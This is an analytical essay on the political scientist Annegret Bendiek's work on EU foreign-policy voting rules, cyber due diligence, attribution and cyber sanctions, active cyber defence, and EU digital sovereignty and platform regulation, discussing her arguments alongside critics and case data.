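# Annegret Bendiek on EU Cybersecurity, Digital Sovereignty and AI Governance

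## Bendiek's career and her account of EU foreign policy

Annegret Bendiek is a German political scientist who writes on the European Union's foreign policy and its rules for digital technology. She works at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs), a Berlin institute that advises the German parliament and government. Her work matters for AI governance because the EU regulates AI much as it regulates data and cybersecurity, through the law of its single market, and she has long studied how much the EU can achieve through such law when its foreign policy is weak. She treats AI as a matter of rules, markets and power between states.

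According to SWP, Bendiek was an assistant professor of political science at the University of Bielefeld from 2003 to 2005 and then joined the institute, where she has stayed. She was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation for transatlantic relations, from August 2013 to April 2014, and spent the following six months on the policy planning staff of the German Foreign Office. From 2020 to 2023 she was deputy head of SWP's EU/Europe research division, and in April 2025 the institute listed her as a senior fellow. One of her projects was an AI-based scenario analysis of relations between the EU and China in digital politics, which SWP, the consultancy Deloitte and Viadrina University ran in 2018 and 2019.

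Since March 2022 Bendiek has headed the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium that collects data on cyberattacks and on how governments respond to them. The German and Danish foreign ministries fund it. She and her SWP colleagues Max Becker, Camille Borrett and Paul Bochtler used the data in SWP's *Taming National Interests within the CFSP* (2024). By March 2024 the repository had recorded about 2,700 serious attacks, 405 of them on EU member states. Of the serious attacks on member states since 2009, 44 per cent hit critical infrastructure, mostly in transport and finance.

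### Market law and foreign policy

Much of Bendiek's work concerns the gap between how the EU makes law for its single market and how it makes foreign policy. For market law, the European Commission proposes a text, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve. The Council can decide by qualified majority, meaning a large majority of states that also represents a large majority of the population. The resulting laws, such as the AI Act, bind companies and governments, and the European Court of Justice enforces them.

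Bendiek, Kempin and von Ondarza (2018) explain in *Qualified Majority Voting and Flexible Integration for a More Effective CFSP?* that ministers decide unanimously in the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), with few exceptions, and that Parliament has no right of co-decision. One government can therefore block a sanction or a common declaration. On most other subjects a majority could overrule it, although Bendiek and her co-authors add that the Council seldom uses this power. The EU thus acts most forcefully where it can treat a problem as a question of market rules, and finds it much harder to reach a common position towards Russia, China or the United States. Cybersecurity involves both market rules and foreign policy.

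### From transformation to resilience

Bendiek (2017), in *A Paradigm Shift in the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy*, argued that the EU had replaced one idea of its role in the world with another. Under the older idea, transformation, the EU would change neighbouring countries by offering membership, trade and money in return for reform, and by setting an example. Bendiek identifies two academic versions of this idea. Ian Manners described the EU as a "normative power", an actor able to define what counts as normal in world politics. Ulrich Beck and Edgar Grande saw a "cosmopolitan empire" that states join voluntarily, with no sharp border between inside and outside, so that EU rules also reach countries that have no vote on them. Bendiek cites the roughly €3 billion the EU paid for refugees in Turkey as an example of incentives extending that reach.

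She concludes that the approach largely failed. The EU could not contain the effects of war and disorder in Africa and the Middle East, and she considers the overall results of its policy towards neighbouring states negative. She attributes this partly to the way the policy is designed. Governments put security and wealth first, and because each can object, they often agree only on the lowest common denominator. Money was also short, with €15 billion for sixteen neighbouring states over seven years and €327 million in 2017 for missions under the foreign-policy budget. The EU has no troops of its own and relies on those its members lend, so individual governments can use common missions for national ends. By 2017 it had agreed on little beyond dialogue and a list of possible sanctions in response to hybrid threats, which mix coercion and infiltration below the threshold of declared war.

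Some of these reasons count against transformation itself, and others only against how the EU pursued it. Bendiek herself notes that the conditions attached to EU support became much weaker once Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker ruled out any enlargement during his term. A policy that has lost its main reward and most of its funds may fail even if it was right in principle.

Resilience became the guiding term with the EU's Global Strategy of June 2016, a non-binding document written by a team led by the Italian political scientist Nathalie Tocci. Resilience means the capacity to resist shocks and recover from them. Bendiek distinguishes an external reading, in which the danger comes from outside the Union through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, natural disasters, terrorism and uncontrolled migration, from an internal one, in which any breach of EU law weakens the Union, even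 a breach by a member state. Her example of the internal reading is the Commission's threat in July 2017 to start proceedings against Poland over its court reform.

The internal reading gives judges an unusual role in foreign policy. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that covered transfers of personal data to the United States, in a case that the Austrian Max Schrems had brought over his Facebook data. The Commission then had to negotiate a replacement. In July 2017 the Court rejected a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because it violated the basic rights of EU citizens. Bendiek counts such judgments as part of Europe's resilience. They also changed the EU's dealings with two allies without a unanimous vote of foreign ministers, which helps to explain why she expects so much from law.

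"Resilience" is probably too vague to guide a decision. Critics of the Global Strategy, whom Bendiek cites, complained that it often left open who should be resilient against what, in which context and with what resources. Her distinction between internal and external resilience answers part of this complaint. A court can test internal resilience by establishing whether a government has broken EU law, but there is no such test for external resilience. The two can also conflict, and the concept includes no rule for deciding which comes first. In February 2017 EU leaders agreed to strengthen Libya's border guard so that it would intercept more migrants, which served external resilience as the governments understood it. Médecins Sans Frontières had objected that detaining people in Libya contradicts the EU's principles of human dignity and the rule of law, which internal resilience should protect.

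Doubts about the term "resilience" have persisted. Rudloff (2022) asks in the subtitle of *Wirtschaftliche Resilienz*, a study from Bendiek's own institute, whether economic resilience is a compass or a catchword. The German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS) warns in *Security and Peace after the MSC 2026* that the term can become an empty phrase without a consistently holistic approach. Bendiek's use of it describes well how EU priorities changed after 2014, but a minister choosing between two policies would still need to know which threat matters most and what sacrifices are acceptable.

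Bendiek saw early that making the EU less vulnerable could weaken the multilateral order. That order rests on states needing one another, but interdependence also makes them vulnerable to one another, so a Union that wants to be less vulnerable tends to loosen its ties. In 2017 she therefore advised against "strategic autonomy" and in favour of "strategic intertwining", above all with the United States and Britain. Six years later, in *Majority Voting on Foreign Policy Decisions*, Bendiek (2023) wrote that interdependence now often means vulnerability, and that new systemic conflicts call for European sovereignty and open strategic autonomy. She names Russia's war against Ukraine as the event that changed the context.

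She developed the thesis in two books. In *Europa verteidigen* ("Defending Europe", Kohlhammer), Bendiek (2018) discusses why transformation failed and then turns to a foreign policy built on resilience, with a section on Europe as a global regulatory power. The later *Europas Resilienz* ("Europe's Resilience") puts more weight on circumstances. According to the book's blurb, the EU could pursue its ambition to transform others because the United States protected it militarily and its model of society had no plausible rival. That environment has changed radically. If this explanation is right, a larger budget for the neighbourhood would not have saved the old policy, and the shift to resilience was more an adjustment to new circumstances than a choice.

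### More security policy, no more capacity to act

A turn towards protection does not by itself enable the EU's 27 governments to act together. *Strengthening Europe's Capacity to Act in Foreign and Security Policy* (Becker, Bendiek and Kempin 2025), first published in German in March 2025, addresses this problem. Its key term is securitisation, coined by scholars of the Copenhagen School in the 1990s. A government securitises an issue when it presents the issue as a threat to the population and so wins acceptance for military measures it could not otherwise push through.

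The three authors find this pattern across EU external action since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By early 2025 the EU had adopted sixteen packages of sanctions against Russia, covering more than 1,800 individuals and 500 organisations. It had signed agreements with Tunisia, Egypt and Mauritania to control migration, and others with Rwanda, Chile and Australia to secure raw materials. The European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget that pays for military aid, grew from €5.69 billion to €17 billion. The Commission gained the most power because it extended market rules to arms purchases, which national governments had previously kept under their own control.

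The authors argue that the method stops working when member states disagree. The EU announced a strategy of "de-risking", or reducing dangerous dependencies, towards China, but its list of critical technologies to be withheld from Beijing was so short that the authors saw it as a lowest common denominator. France favoured punitive tariffs on Chinese goods, while critics in Germany feared a trade war. The arms sector also remains fragmented despite new defence funds, with the larger states maintaining duplicate capabilities.

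The evidence for this limit is good. The further claim that securitisation distracts from institutional reform is harder to establish because, by the same account, attempts at reform had failed before the war. Governments may have turned to new funds because reform was already blocked. In June 2024 the member states also opened accession negotiations with Ukraine and Moldova, which fits poorly with a simple story of protection replacing transformation, since enlargement is the EU's oldest means of transformation.

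As remedies, the paper's summary proposes either the Europeanisation of NATO's European pillar or the "communitarisation" of foreign and defence policy, which would bring both policies under the ordinary EU method. The conclusion instead puts communitarisation first, with majority voting and large sums from the EU budget, joint borrowing and the European Investment Bank. If that fails, it proposes a European Security Council outside the EU treaties, with at least Germany, France, Poland and the United Kingdom as members. The paper does not explain how this council would relate to NATO. It recommends "hard balancing" towards Washington, meaning the building of counter-power, which is very different from the intertwining that Bendiek advised in 2017.

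### The argument over majority voting

Nearly all of these proposals involve majority voting. The argument for it begins with the veto, which member states used at least thirty times between 2016 and 2022 to stop or delay foreign-policy measures, according to a report for the European Parliament cited in European Business Review's *Making EU Foreign Policy More Effective* (2023). In 2024, Bendiek and her co-authors added the example of the February 2022 attack on the KA-SAT satellite network, after which, they wrote, the unanimity requirement prevented additional sanctions against Russia.

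Bendiek wants a gradual change, overseen by the European Parliament. The 2024 SWP paper sets out the stages for cyber policy, which it considers a good testing ground because attacks cross borders and the field has so far seen little party conflict. First, ministers would decide by majority on preventive and stabilising measures, such as training with the African Union or a declaration by the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat. If that worked, majority voting would extend to sanctions and finally to coercive measures under international law. The member states would set the timetable together with the national parliaments and the European Parliament.

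Small states have the most to lose from majority voting. Unanimity gives Malta the same veto as Germany, whereas a blocking minority of four states must represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, which a handful of small countries cannot reach without a large ally. Bendiek herself warned, in the 2018 SWP paper with Kempin and von Ondarza, that majority voting is problematic if it weakens the EU's legitimacy at home and its credibility abroad. The three preferred flexible cooperation among willing states in the medium term and, in the long term, common threat analysis and intelligence to build a shared strategic culture.

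Matthias Dembinski of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt takes this objection further in *The EU as a Security and Military Actor in Uncertain Times* (2026). He argues that common armed forces would require at least majority voting and a strong central authority, which would make the Union resemble a state. In his view, citizens would not transfer their loyalty along with these powers. National publics might instead feel that they had lost their right to govern themselves, which could lead to protest and fragmentation. Because his argument concerns the use of force, it is a strong objection to the last stage of Bendiek's plan but a much weaker one to voting on a diplomatic statement.

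Bendiek and her co-authors respond by proposing a "sovereignty safety net". A government could still invoke a vital national interest, as the treaty already allows where majority voting applies, but it would have to justify this in a political declaration and account for the burden on others. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and tools such as EuRepoC, could help check the claim against threat data. A government could also abstain without blocking the others, as Hungary did over military equipment for Ukraine.

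This would reassure a government that fears being overruled without warning. It offers less to one that wants to keep the final decision, because the paper argues that common European interests should always rank above national ones, and that states less exposed to an attack should not be able to form a blocking minority. Bendiek leads EuRepoC, the proposed reviewer, and both governments that fund it belong to the Group of Friends, the twelve states that have campaigned for majority voting since 2023. States outside the group would have reason to ask for a more independent reviewer.

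It is also uncertain how much the unanimity rule explains. The German Federal Foreign Office says that the EU agreed on ten sanctions packages against Russia despite the rule, and six more followed under it. Only nine of the 1,790 CFSP decisions that Bendiek and her colleagues examined concerned hostile cyber activity, which could reflect vetoes or a lack of will. Their figures on national responses suggest that will matters. Estonia reacted politically to 44 per cent of the attacks it suffered and the Netherlands to 4 per cent, and neither needed an EU vote to react. Majority voting would stop one state from blocking a decision, but it would not make a reluctant majority act. Bendiek and her colleagues also name differences in forensic skill and threat perception as further obstacles.

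The reform would be hard to achieve in any case. A bridging clause in the treaty allows a switch to majority voting without treaty change, but all governments must agree to use it, and it excludes decisions with military or defence implications. It may therefore not cover part of Bendiek's last stage. SWP's *The State of Consensus in the EU* reports that attempts to use such clauses have failed, and in 2025 Becker, Bendiek and Kempin expected conflicting interests to keep preventing reform. Dembinski is also sceptical of their fallback, the European Security Council. He doubts that excluded countries would accept a lower rank or that the large ones share enough interests to lead together. He expects European states to take over more of NATO's existing structures, an option that Becker, Bendiek and Kempin mention in their summary but leave out of their conclusion.

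## Cybersecurity: due diligence, attribution and active defence

When hackers in one country attack networks in another, the victims' government has to decide what it can demand of the state the hackers operated from, how certain it must be of their identity, and whether it may act against their computers. Bendiek has written on these questions for a decade, often with co-authors. She still prefers law and diplomacy, but her position on active defence has softened considerably.

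### Due diligence

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory or networks to harm other states. Bendiek (2016), in *Due Diligence in Cyberspace*, traces the principle to the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. Its reason was that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned passing ships, although the Court did not establish that Albania had laid them.

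A state is responsible for a cyberattack if its agents, or people acting on its instructions, carried it out. Whoever the attackers were, a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it left its infrastructure insecure, ignored an attack from its territory or refused to help other states investigate.

This matters most when the attackers are criminals. In SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), Bendiek, Jakob Bund and Mika Kerttunen recount how the Russian ransomware group DarkSide encrypted the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, a large US fuel pipeline operator, in May 2021. The company stopped deliveries as a precaution, and petrol stations on the East Coast ran short. To blame Russia for the attack itself, the United States would have needed proof that the group worked for the Russian state. To hold Russia responsible for its own inaction under due diligence, it would need proof only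 that the Russian authorities knew what the group was doing and failed to take steps they could reasonably have taken.

Bendiek interprets the principle of due diligence broadly. She rejects the usual German translation, *Sorgfaltspflicht* (duty of care), because it covers only restrictions on a state's own conduct, and prefers *Sorgfaltsverantwortung* (responsibility for care). She argues that states must answer to one another for the effects their domestic rules have abroad. She therefore wants German and European policymakers to coordinate cyber policies at EU level, open rule-making to parliaments and civil society as well as companies, and put civilian measures before military ones. She also wants the principle to bind network operators and private users, with arbitration bodies overseeing it in the long term.

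The Corfu Channel judgment does not support the demands for openness and civilian control. A state could meet its duty to other states by securing its networks through a military agency that consults nobody. These demands need separate arguments, and Bendiek offers some. For example, whole passages from trade associations' position papers reappeared in proposed amendments during the drafting of the EU's data protection law, which is a good reason to worry about who writes the rules.

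The legal force of due diligence in cyberspace is in dispute. In 2000 the UN General Assembly called on states to eliminate safe havens for computer criminals, and in 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not let others use their territory to attack foreign infrastructure, but the experts' norms are voluntary. In *Due Diligence and the futility of creating norms in cyberspace*, Stefan Soesanto considers European policymakers' hopes for the principle forlorn. He quotes the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which says that a state must not "knowingly" allow harmful use of its infrastructure. This wording gives governments an easy defence, since they can always deny having known. A study on the EuRepoC website likewise concludes that the norm still lacks shared recognition among states, and that Russia and China undermine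 it by working through non-state groups.

The legal scholar Matthias Kettemann takes the opposite view in *Die normative Ordnung der Cyber-Sicherheit*, deriving preventive duties from customary international law, especially the duty to cooperate. He and Soesanto may disagree less than it appears, because a duty can exist in law while hostile states ignore it. Bendiek conceded in 2016 that worldwide agreement on a binding interpretation was unlikely in the short term. A norm that attackers ignore can still help their victims if it justifies a response. Bendiek and her colleague Matthias Schulze write in SWP's *Attribution* (2021) that a state may resort to active cyber defence when another fails in its due diligence.

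### Cyber diplomacy and the EU toolbox

Such norms depend on diplomats who can negotiate them and object when a state breaks them. Bendiek and Kettemann's *Revisiting the EU Cybersecurity Strategy* (SWP, 2021) criticises the strategy that the European Commission and the EU's High Representative presented in December 2020. The strategy included plans for a Joint Cyber Unit and a network of security centres, but Bendiek and Kettemann found no concrete examples of how the EU would build confidence with states outside it. They wanted the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to have more staff, money and legal powers, and a proper procedure for attributing attacks. They also called for parliamentarians to take part consistently in the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society.

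Their case for diplomacy relies on the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who argues that norms and the fear of unintended costs can deter attackers. They suggest that the absence of a "cyberwar" so far may show that such deterrence works. This is weak evidence, since states may have avoided open cyberwar because espionage and limited sabotage serve them better. The NotPetya attack, which disrupted Ukraine's central bank and Kyiv's airport, also came only two years after the UN experts had agreed that states should not attack critical infrastructure.

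In June 2017 the Council agreed to create the cyber diplomacy toolbox, a list of responses to cyberattacks in order of severity. It begins with dialogue and training for other countries, then moves to diplomatic protests, joint declarations and sanctions. It ends with the treaty clauses under which member states help one another after a disaster or an armed attack. In *The EU as a force for peace in international cyber diplomacy*, Bendiek (2018) advised the EU to keep to this gradual plan as military activity in cyberspace increased.

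On 17 May 2019 the Council added a legal basis for cyber sanctions, which consist of travel bans and asset freezes. They apply to people and organisations behind attacks from outside the EU that have, or could have, a significant effect. The EU does not formally accuse a hacker's government when it lists the hacker. Each member state decides for itself whether to make that accusation.

### Attribution: from an incident to a sanction

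Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Bendiek and Schulze distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. For technical attribution, investigators compare traces on the affected computers with the tools and habits of known groups. This can link attacks to one another, but it seldom reveals who carried them out or ordered them, and attackers plant false clues. Some observers first blamed Islamic State for the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, but investigators later classed it as a Russian false-flag operation.

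Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit, in public or through diplomatic channels. A government may also stay silent to protect its sources or avoid a crisis. Legal attribution assigns liability to a person or a state and requires evidence that can stand up in court, which limits the use of secret intelligence. It also depends on the type of attack. Espionage breaks most countries' criminal law but not international law, while an operation comparable to an armed attack can give the victim a right of self-defence.

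A sanction begins with a national investigation. Police, intelligence services and emergency response teams collect evidence, and any member state can propose a measure from the toolbox. A Council committee of national officials, the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues, examines the facts and the legal case and asks the EU's intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, for its assessment. The officials rate their confidence on a probability scale. The member states' ambassadors then decide whether the case needs more work or can go to ministers, who must agree unanimously. The Council publishes its reasons and the names of those sanctioned, who can challenge their listing before the EU's Court of Justice.

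Bendiek and Schulze examined the five cases behind the first EU cyber sanctions. They compared the criteria in the EU regulation with what governments, prosecutors and security companies had published about each attack. The Five Eyes in the table are the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Case | What happened | Public attribution | EU sanctions | Time from attack |
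|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag hack | From 30 April 2015, intruders took at least 16 gigabytes of data from the German parliament | Germany, autumn 2018 (Russia) | 22 October 2020 | 5 years 6 months |
| Cloud Hopper | From 2016, spies entered companies through their IT service providers | United States, December 2018 (China) | 30 July 2020 | About 4 years |
| WannaCry | In May 2017, ransomware hit about 230,000 computers and caused damage of about $4 billion | United States and Britain, December 2017 (North Korea) | 30 July 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
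| NotPetya | In June 2017, malware that destroyed data spread from Ukrainian tax software and caused damage of about $10 billion | Five Eyes, February 2018 (Russia) | 30 July 2020 | 3 years 1 month |
| OPCW | In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian agents preparing to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague | Netherlands, October 2018 (Russia) | 30 July 2020 | 2 years 3 months |

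The response to the Bundestag hack took longest. On 30 April 2015 an employee of the Left Party's parliamentary group apparently opened a link in a forged United Nations email. By 6 May the intruders had reached up to 50 further systems. In June Claudio Guarnieri, a security researcher working for the Left Party group, suggested that the culprit was APT 28, a hacker group with links to Russia. A year later the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service blamed the Russian state. The German government did so only in autumn 2018, after the US had indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the hacking of the Democratic Party. Chancellor Merkel spoke of "hard evidence" in May 2020, and on 22 October the Council sanctioned a GRU unit and two of its officers.

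Bendiek and Schulze partly attribute such delays to the unanimity rule and recommend majority voting on cyber sanctions. The dates of the Bundestag case offer little support for this explanation. Four of the five and a half years had passed before the sanctions regime existed, and Germany had waited more than three years to accuse Russia. The Council imposed the sanctions five months after Merkel spoke. The OPCW case fits their argument better. The Dutch had seized the agents' equipment and published their findings within six months, but the EU took fourteen months after creating the regime to impose sanctions.

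The study is strongest on evidence. EU governments relied heavily on the Five Eyes and on US security companies. A British tip-off helped the Dutch stop the OPCW operation, and German investigators drew on US findings about the Bundestag hack. Some of the evidence was only circumstantial, such as working hours that matched a time zone or an IP address in a certain city, whereas the agents in The Hague carried taxi receipts and phones whose call logs led to GRU headquarters. The EU published much thinner reasons for its sanctions than US prosecutors gave in their indictments, although those on the EU list can go to court. Only six of the 27 member states publicly backed the 2020 sanctions against Russia.

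The choice of cases was also inconsistent. The Council punished espionage in the Bundestag and Cloud Hopper cases but not the theft and publication of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, which was a clearer attempt to influence an election. It applied the same kinds of sanction to data theft and to NotPetya. The regulation provides little guidance on distinguishing such cases. A table accompanying *Cyber Sanctions* (Bendiek and Schulze 2021) shows that both espionage cases involved all four kinds of action by which the EU defines a cyberattack, while NotPetya involved only three. NotPetya was more serious by the criteria for damage, but the regulation does not establish how much each criterion counts.

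Bendiek and her co-author recommend tighter legal criteria, a common standard of evidence, stronger EU analysis and harsher responses to destructive attacks than to everyday espionage. They also want a database of incidents, which EuRepoC now provides. Each demand is reasonable, but together they are hard to meet. They want attribution to be faster and better proven, although they note that certainty grows with time. They want governments to publish more evidence, which intelligence services resist because it exposes their sources. Their proposal to separate "necessary" from "sufficient" standards of attribution might ease the conflict, since a protest note needs less proof than a sanction, but they do not specify the thresholds.

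### Do the sanctions deter?

The EU used its cyber sanctions sparingly at first, with two rounds in 2020 and no third until June 2024. The third round included two officers of Russia's FSB intelligence service whom no other country had indicted or sanctioned, a sign that the EU had become less dependent on American cases. In May 2025 the list covered 17 people and four organisations, according to UNN's *EU extends sanctions for cyberattacks until 2026*. A year later it covered 19 people and seven organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*.

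The pace of EU sanctions picked up in 2026. On 13 July the Council of the EU sanctioned nine Russians and four organisations over cyberattacks and other hostile activity, according to its *Timeline*. CNA's *EU, UK hit Russia with joint sanctions over cyber attacks* (2026) reports that Britain acted the same day. The two had never coordinated their cyber sanctions in this way before, and their doing so partly answers Bendiek and Schulze's worry that Brexit had weakened Europe's ability to attribute attacks. On 16 November the Council listed another organisation for attacks on government bodies, infrastructure and companies, according to its *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

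There is little evidence that sanctions or political attribution deter attackers. Bendiek and Schulze did not study how sanctions affected their targets, but they doubted that travel bans would impress Russian intelligence officers who were already subject to the same measures under another EU regime. In 2024 Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen wrote that sanctions had largely been exhausted as an option in the confrontation with the main adversaries, and that political attribution had not perceptibly changed their behaviour.

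A later case supports them. In July 2024 the United States sanctioned two leading members of the hacker group Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. The EU sanctioned both in July 2026 as the leader and chief hacker of a group called Z-Pentest. It holds that group responsible for an attack on a Danish water company in December 2024, five months after the US sanctions, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026). The US sanctions therefore failed to stop these two people, though one case cannot show how many other hackers held back.

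Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen therefore put more hope in technical attribution. If investigators quickly share how a group works, other potential victims can close the same security gaps, even if no government names a culprit. In 2022 the security company Dragos and the US government discovered a toolkit for sabotaging power grids and pipelines before anyone had used it. But success is often temporary. Volt Typhoon, a group with suspected links to the Chinese state, continued its operations after Microsoft exposed it in 2023, and later exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen interpret the use of this flaw as a sign that exposure had made the group's operations harder, but it also shows that the group had the resources to continue.

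### Active cyber defence

If sanctions do not deter and exposure brings only temporary relief, the case for acting directly against attackers becomes stronger. Bendiek and Bund examine this case in SWP's *Shifting Paradigms in Europe's Approach to Cyber Defence* (2023). Active cyber defence covers measures of very different intensity, the mildest of which is diverting harmful traffic from its target. Police can also disable a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, or take over the servers and domain names that attackers use. Deactivating malware on other people's machines is more intrusive. Entering an attacker's systems abroad and shutting them down is more intrusive still, and is what most people mean by a hack-back. Bendiek and Bund note that "active cyber defence" may even include disinformation campaigns and the manipulation of foreign media, so a parliament that authorised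 it in this broad sense would leave unclear which measures it had approved.

Supporters of active defence in Germany argue that the state cannot rely on protection alone. According to Bendiek's SWP (2018) paper, the coalition government that took office that year held that Germany needed cyber weapons, and a legal basis for using them, to respond to attacks such as those on the Bundestag in 2015 and the government network in 2016. Ordinary policing starts after the damage and cannot reach hackers whom a foreign government shelters. Australia drew this conclusion in 2022, when hackers stole and published personal and health data of about 40 per cent of the population. It set up a unit of 100 police and intelligence staff to stop criminals before they strike, partly so that the country would not look like an easy target. Bendiek and Bund acknowledge that when some countries disrupt attackers,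 the attackers may turn to countries that do not.

In 2016 Bendiek opposed an offensive strategy, arguing that it would openly contradict due diligence, could escalate conflicts and might start a digital arms race. Because attribution is uncertain, a counterattack could hit the wrong party or cause serious unintended damage. She preferred "deterrence by resilience", which means making systems so robust that attacks achieve little. In 2021 she and Schulze accepted a hack-back as a last resort against an ongoing attack that threatened a state's existence. They added that a decision by all 27 member states would probably come too late in an emergency.

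By 2023 she and Bund held that due diligence does not in itself conflict with active defence, but they set conditions. Governments should define in law which agency may do what, assess the risks of each operation, coordinate with allies and disclose enough for the public to judge the results. They cite the removal of Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany to show why countries must consult each other before one acts on another's territory. They argue that secrecy does not rule out disclosure, since the FBI usually publishes the sworn statement behind its operations to delete malware. Without such openness, other states could not easily tell a defensive intrusion from an attack, and the EU would weaken the norms its own complaints rely on.

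Her earlier objections still apply, but to some measures more than others. To divert traffic or seize a domain, authorities need to know which machine is causing harm, but not who controls it. Retaliation against a foreign state requires much more certainty about who is responsible. The risk to bystanders is harder to avoid, because attackers often work through other people's equipment. In January 2024 US authorities took down a botnet of hijacked home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its activity. The operation set the group back, but it disrupted routers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

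Some measures do not require force. The US military's Cyber Command sends teams to search partner countries' networks for intruders at their request, and by September 2023 it had carried out more than 50 such missions in at least 23 countries. The host country's consent resolves the sovereignty problem, but the missions still require trust. General Aymeric Bonnemaison, head of France's cyber defence command, considered even these missions aggressive because they require deep access to an ally's systems. He suggested a European group that could offer similar help, and Bendiek and Bund suggest that it could be set up under the EU's existing framework for joint defence projects.

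The German government sought a middle course in its National Security Strategy of June 2023. It ruled out hack-backs but promised to review its cyber defence powers, and it was seeking an amendment to the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, to let federal authorities prevent attacks. It had earlier told parliament that the term "hack-back" has no clear definition, so ruling them out left open which operations on foreign systems it would consider acceptable.

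## Digital sovereignty and the Brussels effect

The EU has few ways to punish foreign hackers, but it can set conditions for foreign companies that sell to its roughly 450 million inhabitants. Bendiek considers how far this control over market access can make up for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. She redefines sovereignty to suit a Union that depends on others. With her SWP colleague Isabella Stürzer, she also explains why companies and governments elsewhere follow EU rules.

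### Sovereignty as a process

In *The Impact of the Digital Service Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act*, a statement for a Franco-German expert discussion in the Bundestag, Bendiek (2021) calls sovereignty "more of a process than a status". The term usually refers to a legal status, a state's final say on its own territory. In Bendiek's sense, the EU is sovereign to the extent that its institutions can bring governments, companies and consumer groups together, reach a position openly and defend it in international bodies.

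Bendiek distinguishes digital sovereignty from national autonomy, because she thinks no member state could regulate the large platforms alone. She also distinguishes it from autarky, or producing everything at home. *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital* (Bendiek and Stürzer, 2023) uses semiconductors to show why autarky is unrealistic. One Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, American companies design many of them, and European companies build machines that chipmakers everywhere need.

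The definition suits a Union that cannot be self-sufficient, but it makes failure hard to recognise. When disagreements delayed the EU Chips Act, a law to rebuild chip production in Europe, Bendiek and Stürzer took the delay as evidence that consensus-based decision-making was intact, though this would hardly have helped a carmaker that could not get chips. Their German paper of April 2022, *Die digitale Souveränität der EU ist umstritten* (Bendiek and Stürzer, 2022), is more cautious. It describes EU rules as necessary but not sufficient for digital sovereignty, which also requires factories, large technology companies and infrastructure.

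### Two laws for the platforms

Bendiek's 2021 statement concerns two laws the Commission proposed in December 2020, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). She worried that public debate had moved onto private property, and compared this to a parliament whose building belongs to a company that also controls the volume of the loudspeakers. Competition law had not prevented this. For example, the Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and Facebook went on to dominate the market for short messages.

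The DSA requires online services that carry other people's content to explain why they remove a post or suspend an account, provide a way to complain, and let users report illegal material. Online marketplaces must check the identity of their traders. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also publish a database of the advertisements they show and assess risks such as election manipulation.

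The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", the few companies that other businesses can hardly avoid using to reach customers online. The draft set the financial threshold at €6.5 billion in annual turnover or €65 billion in market value, which legislators later raised to €7.5 billion and €75 billion. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data across its services without the user's consent, and it must let users remove preinstalled apps and install other app stores. These duties apply even if no authority has proved that the company abused its position, a step that slowed older competition cases. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10 per cent under the DMA.

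Bendiek saw the two acts as instruments of European integration as well as consumer protection. Political scientists call removing barriers between national markets negative integration, and making common rules to correct market failures positive integration. The acts do both. The DSA replaces diverging national rules on platforms with a single set and adds duties that few member states could have enforced alone.

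Power therefore also shifts within Europe, from the member states to Brussels. Bendiek warned that Brussels would come to supervise political debate in the member states, since platforms would have to delete politicians' posts that broke the law. She also thought the Commission might gradually displace national bodies such as Germany's Federal Cartel Office. She still supported the acts, but wanted exceptions for non-commercial projects such as Wikipedia, which the draft treated like any other large platform.

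### From market size to political capital

The American legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the market. She named five conditions:

- The EU must have a large market that companies do not want to lose.
- It must have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules.
- Its rules must be strict, so that a product which meets them is usually legal elsewhere.
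- The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
- It must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make different versions for different markets. Bradford calls such products "nondivisible".

When all five hold, companies voluntarily apply the EU rule worldwide. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors at home face the same costs.

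Bendiek and Stürzer added a political explanation, first in SWP's *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022) and then at greater length in their 2023 article. They argue that the EU's influence abroad and its integration at home strengthen each other. A rule negotiated among 27 member states and the EU institutions is hard to reopen, because any change could undo the whole compromise. Foreign governments and companies know this and treat the rule as a lasting commitment. The Commission therefore enters international talks with what they call political capital, a credibility that market size alone would not give it. Member states also know that the EU can spread only rules it has already agreed on, so they have a reason to compromise at home.

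The claim about credibility is plausible, since a negotiator who cannot change a text has good reason to refuse concessions. But it fits awkwardly with Bendiek's case for majority voting in foreign policy. If broad agreement makes EU decisions credible, decisions that a minority opposed should carry less weight abroad. The claim about member states has less support, because Bendiek and Stürzer do not identify a government that accepted a compromise in the hope of seeing the rule spread.

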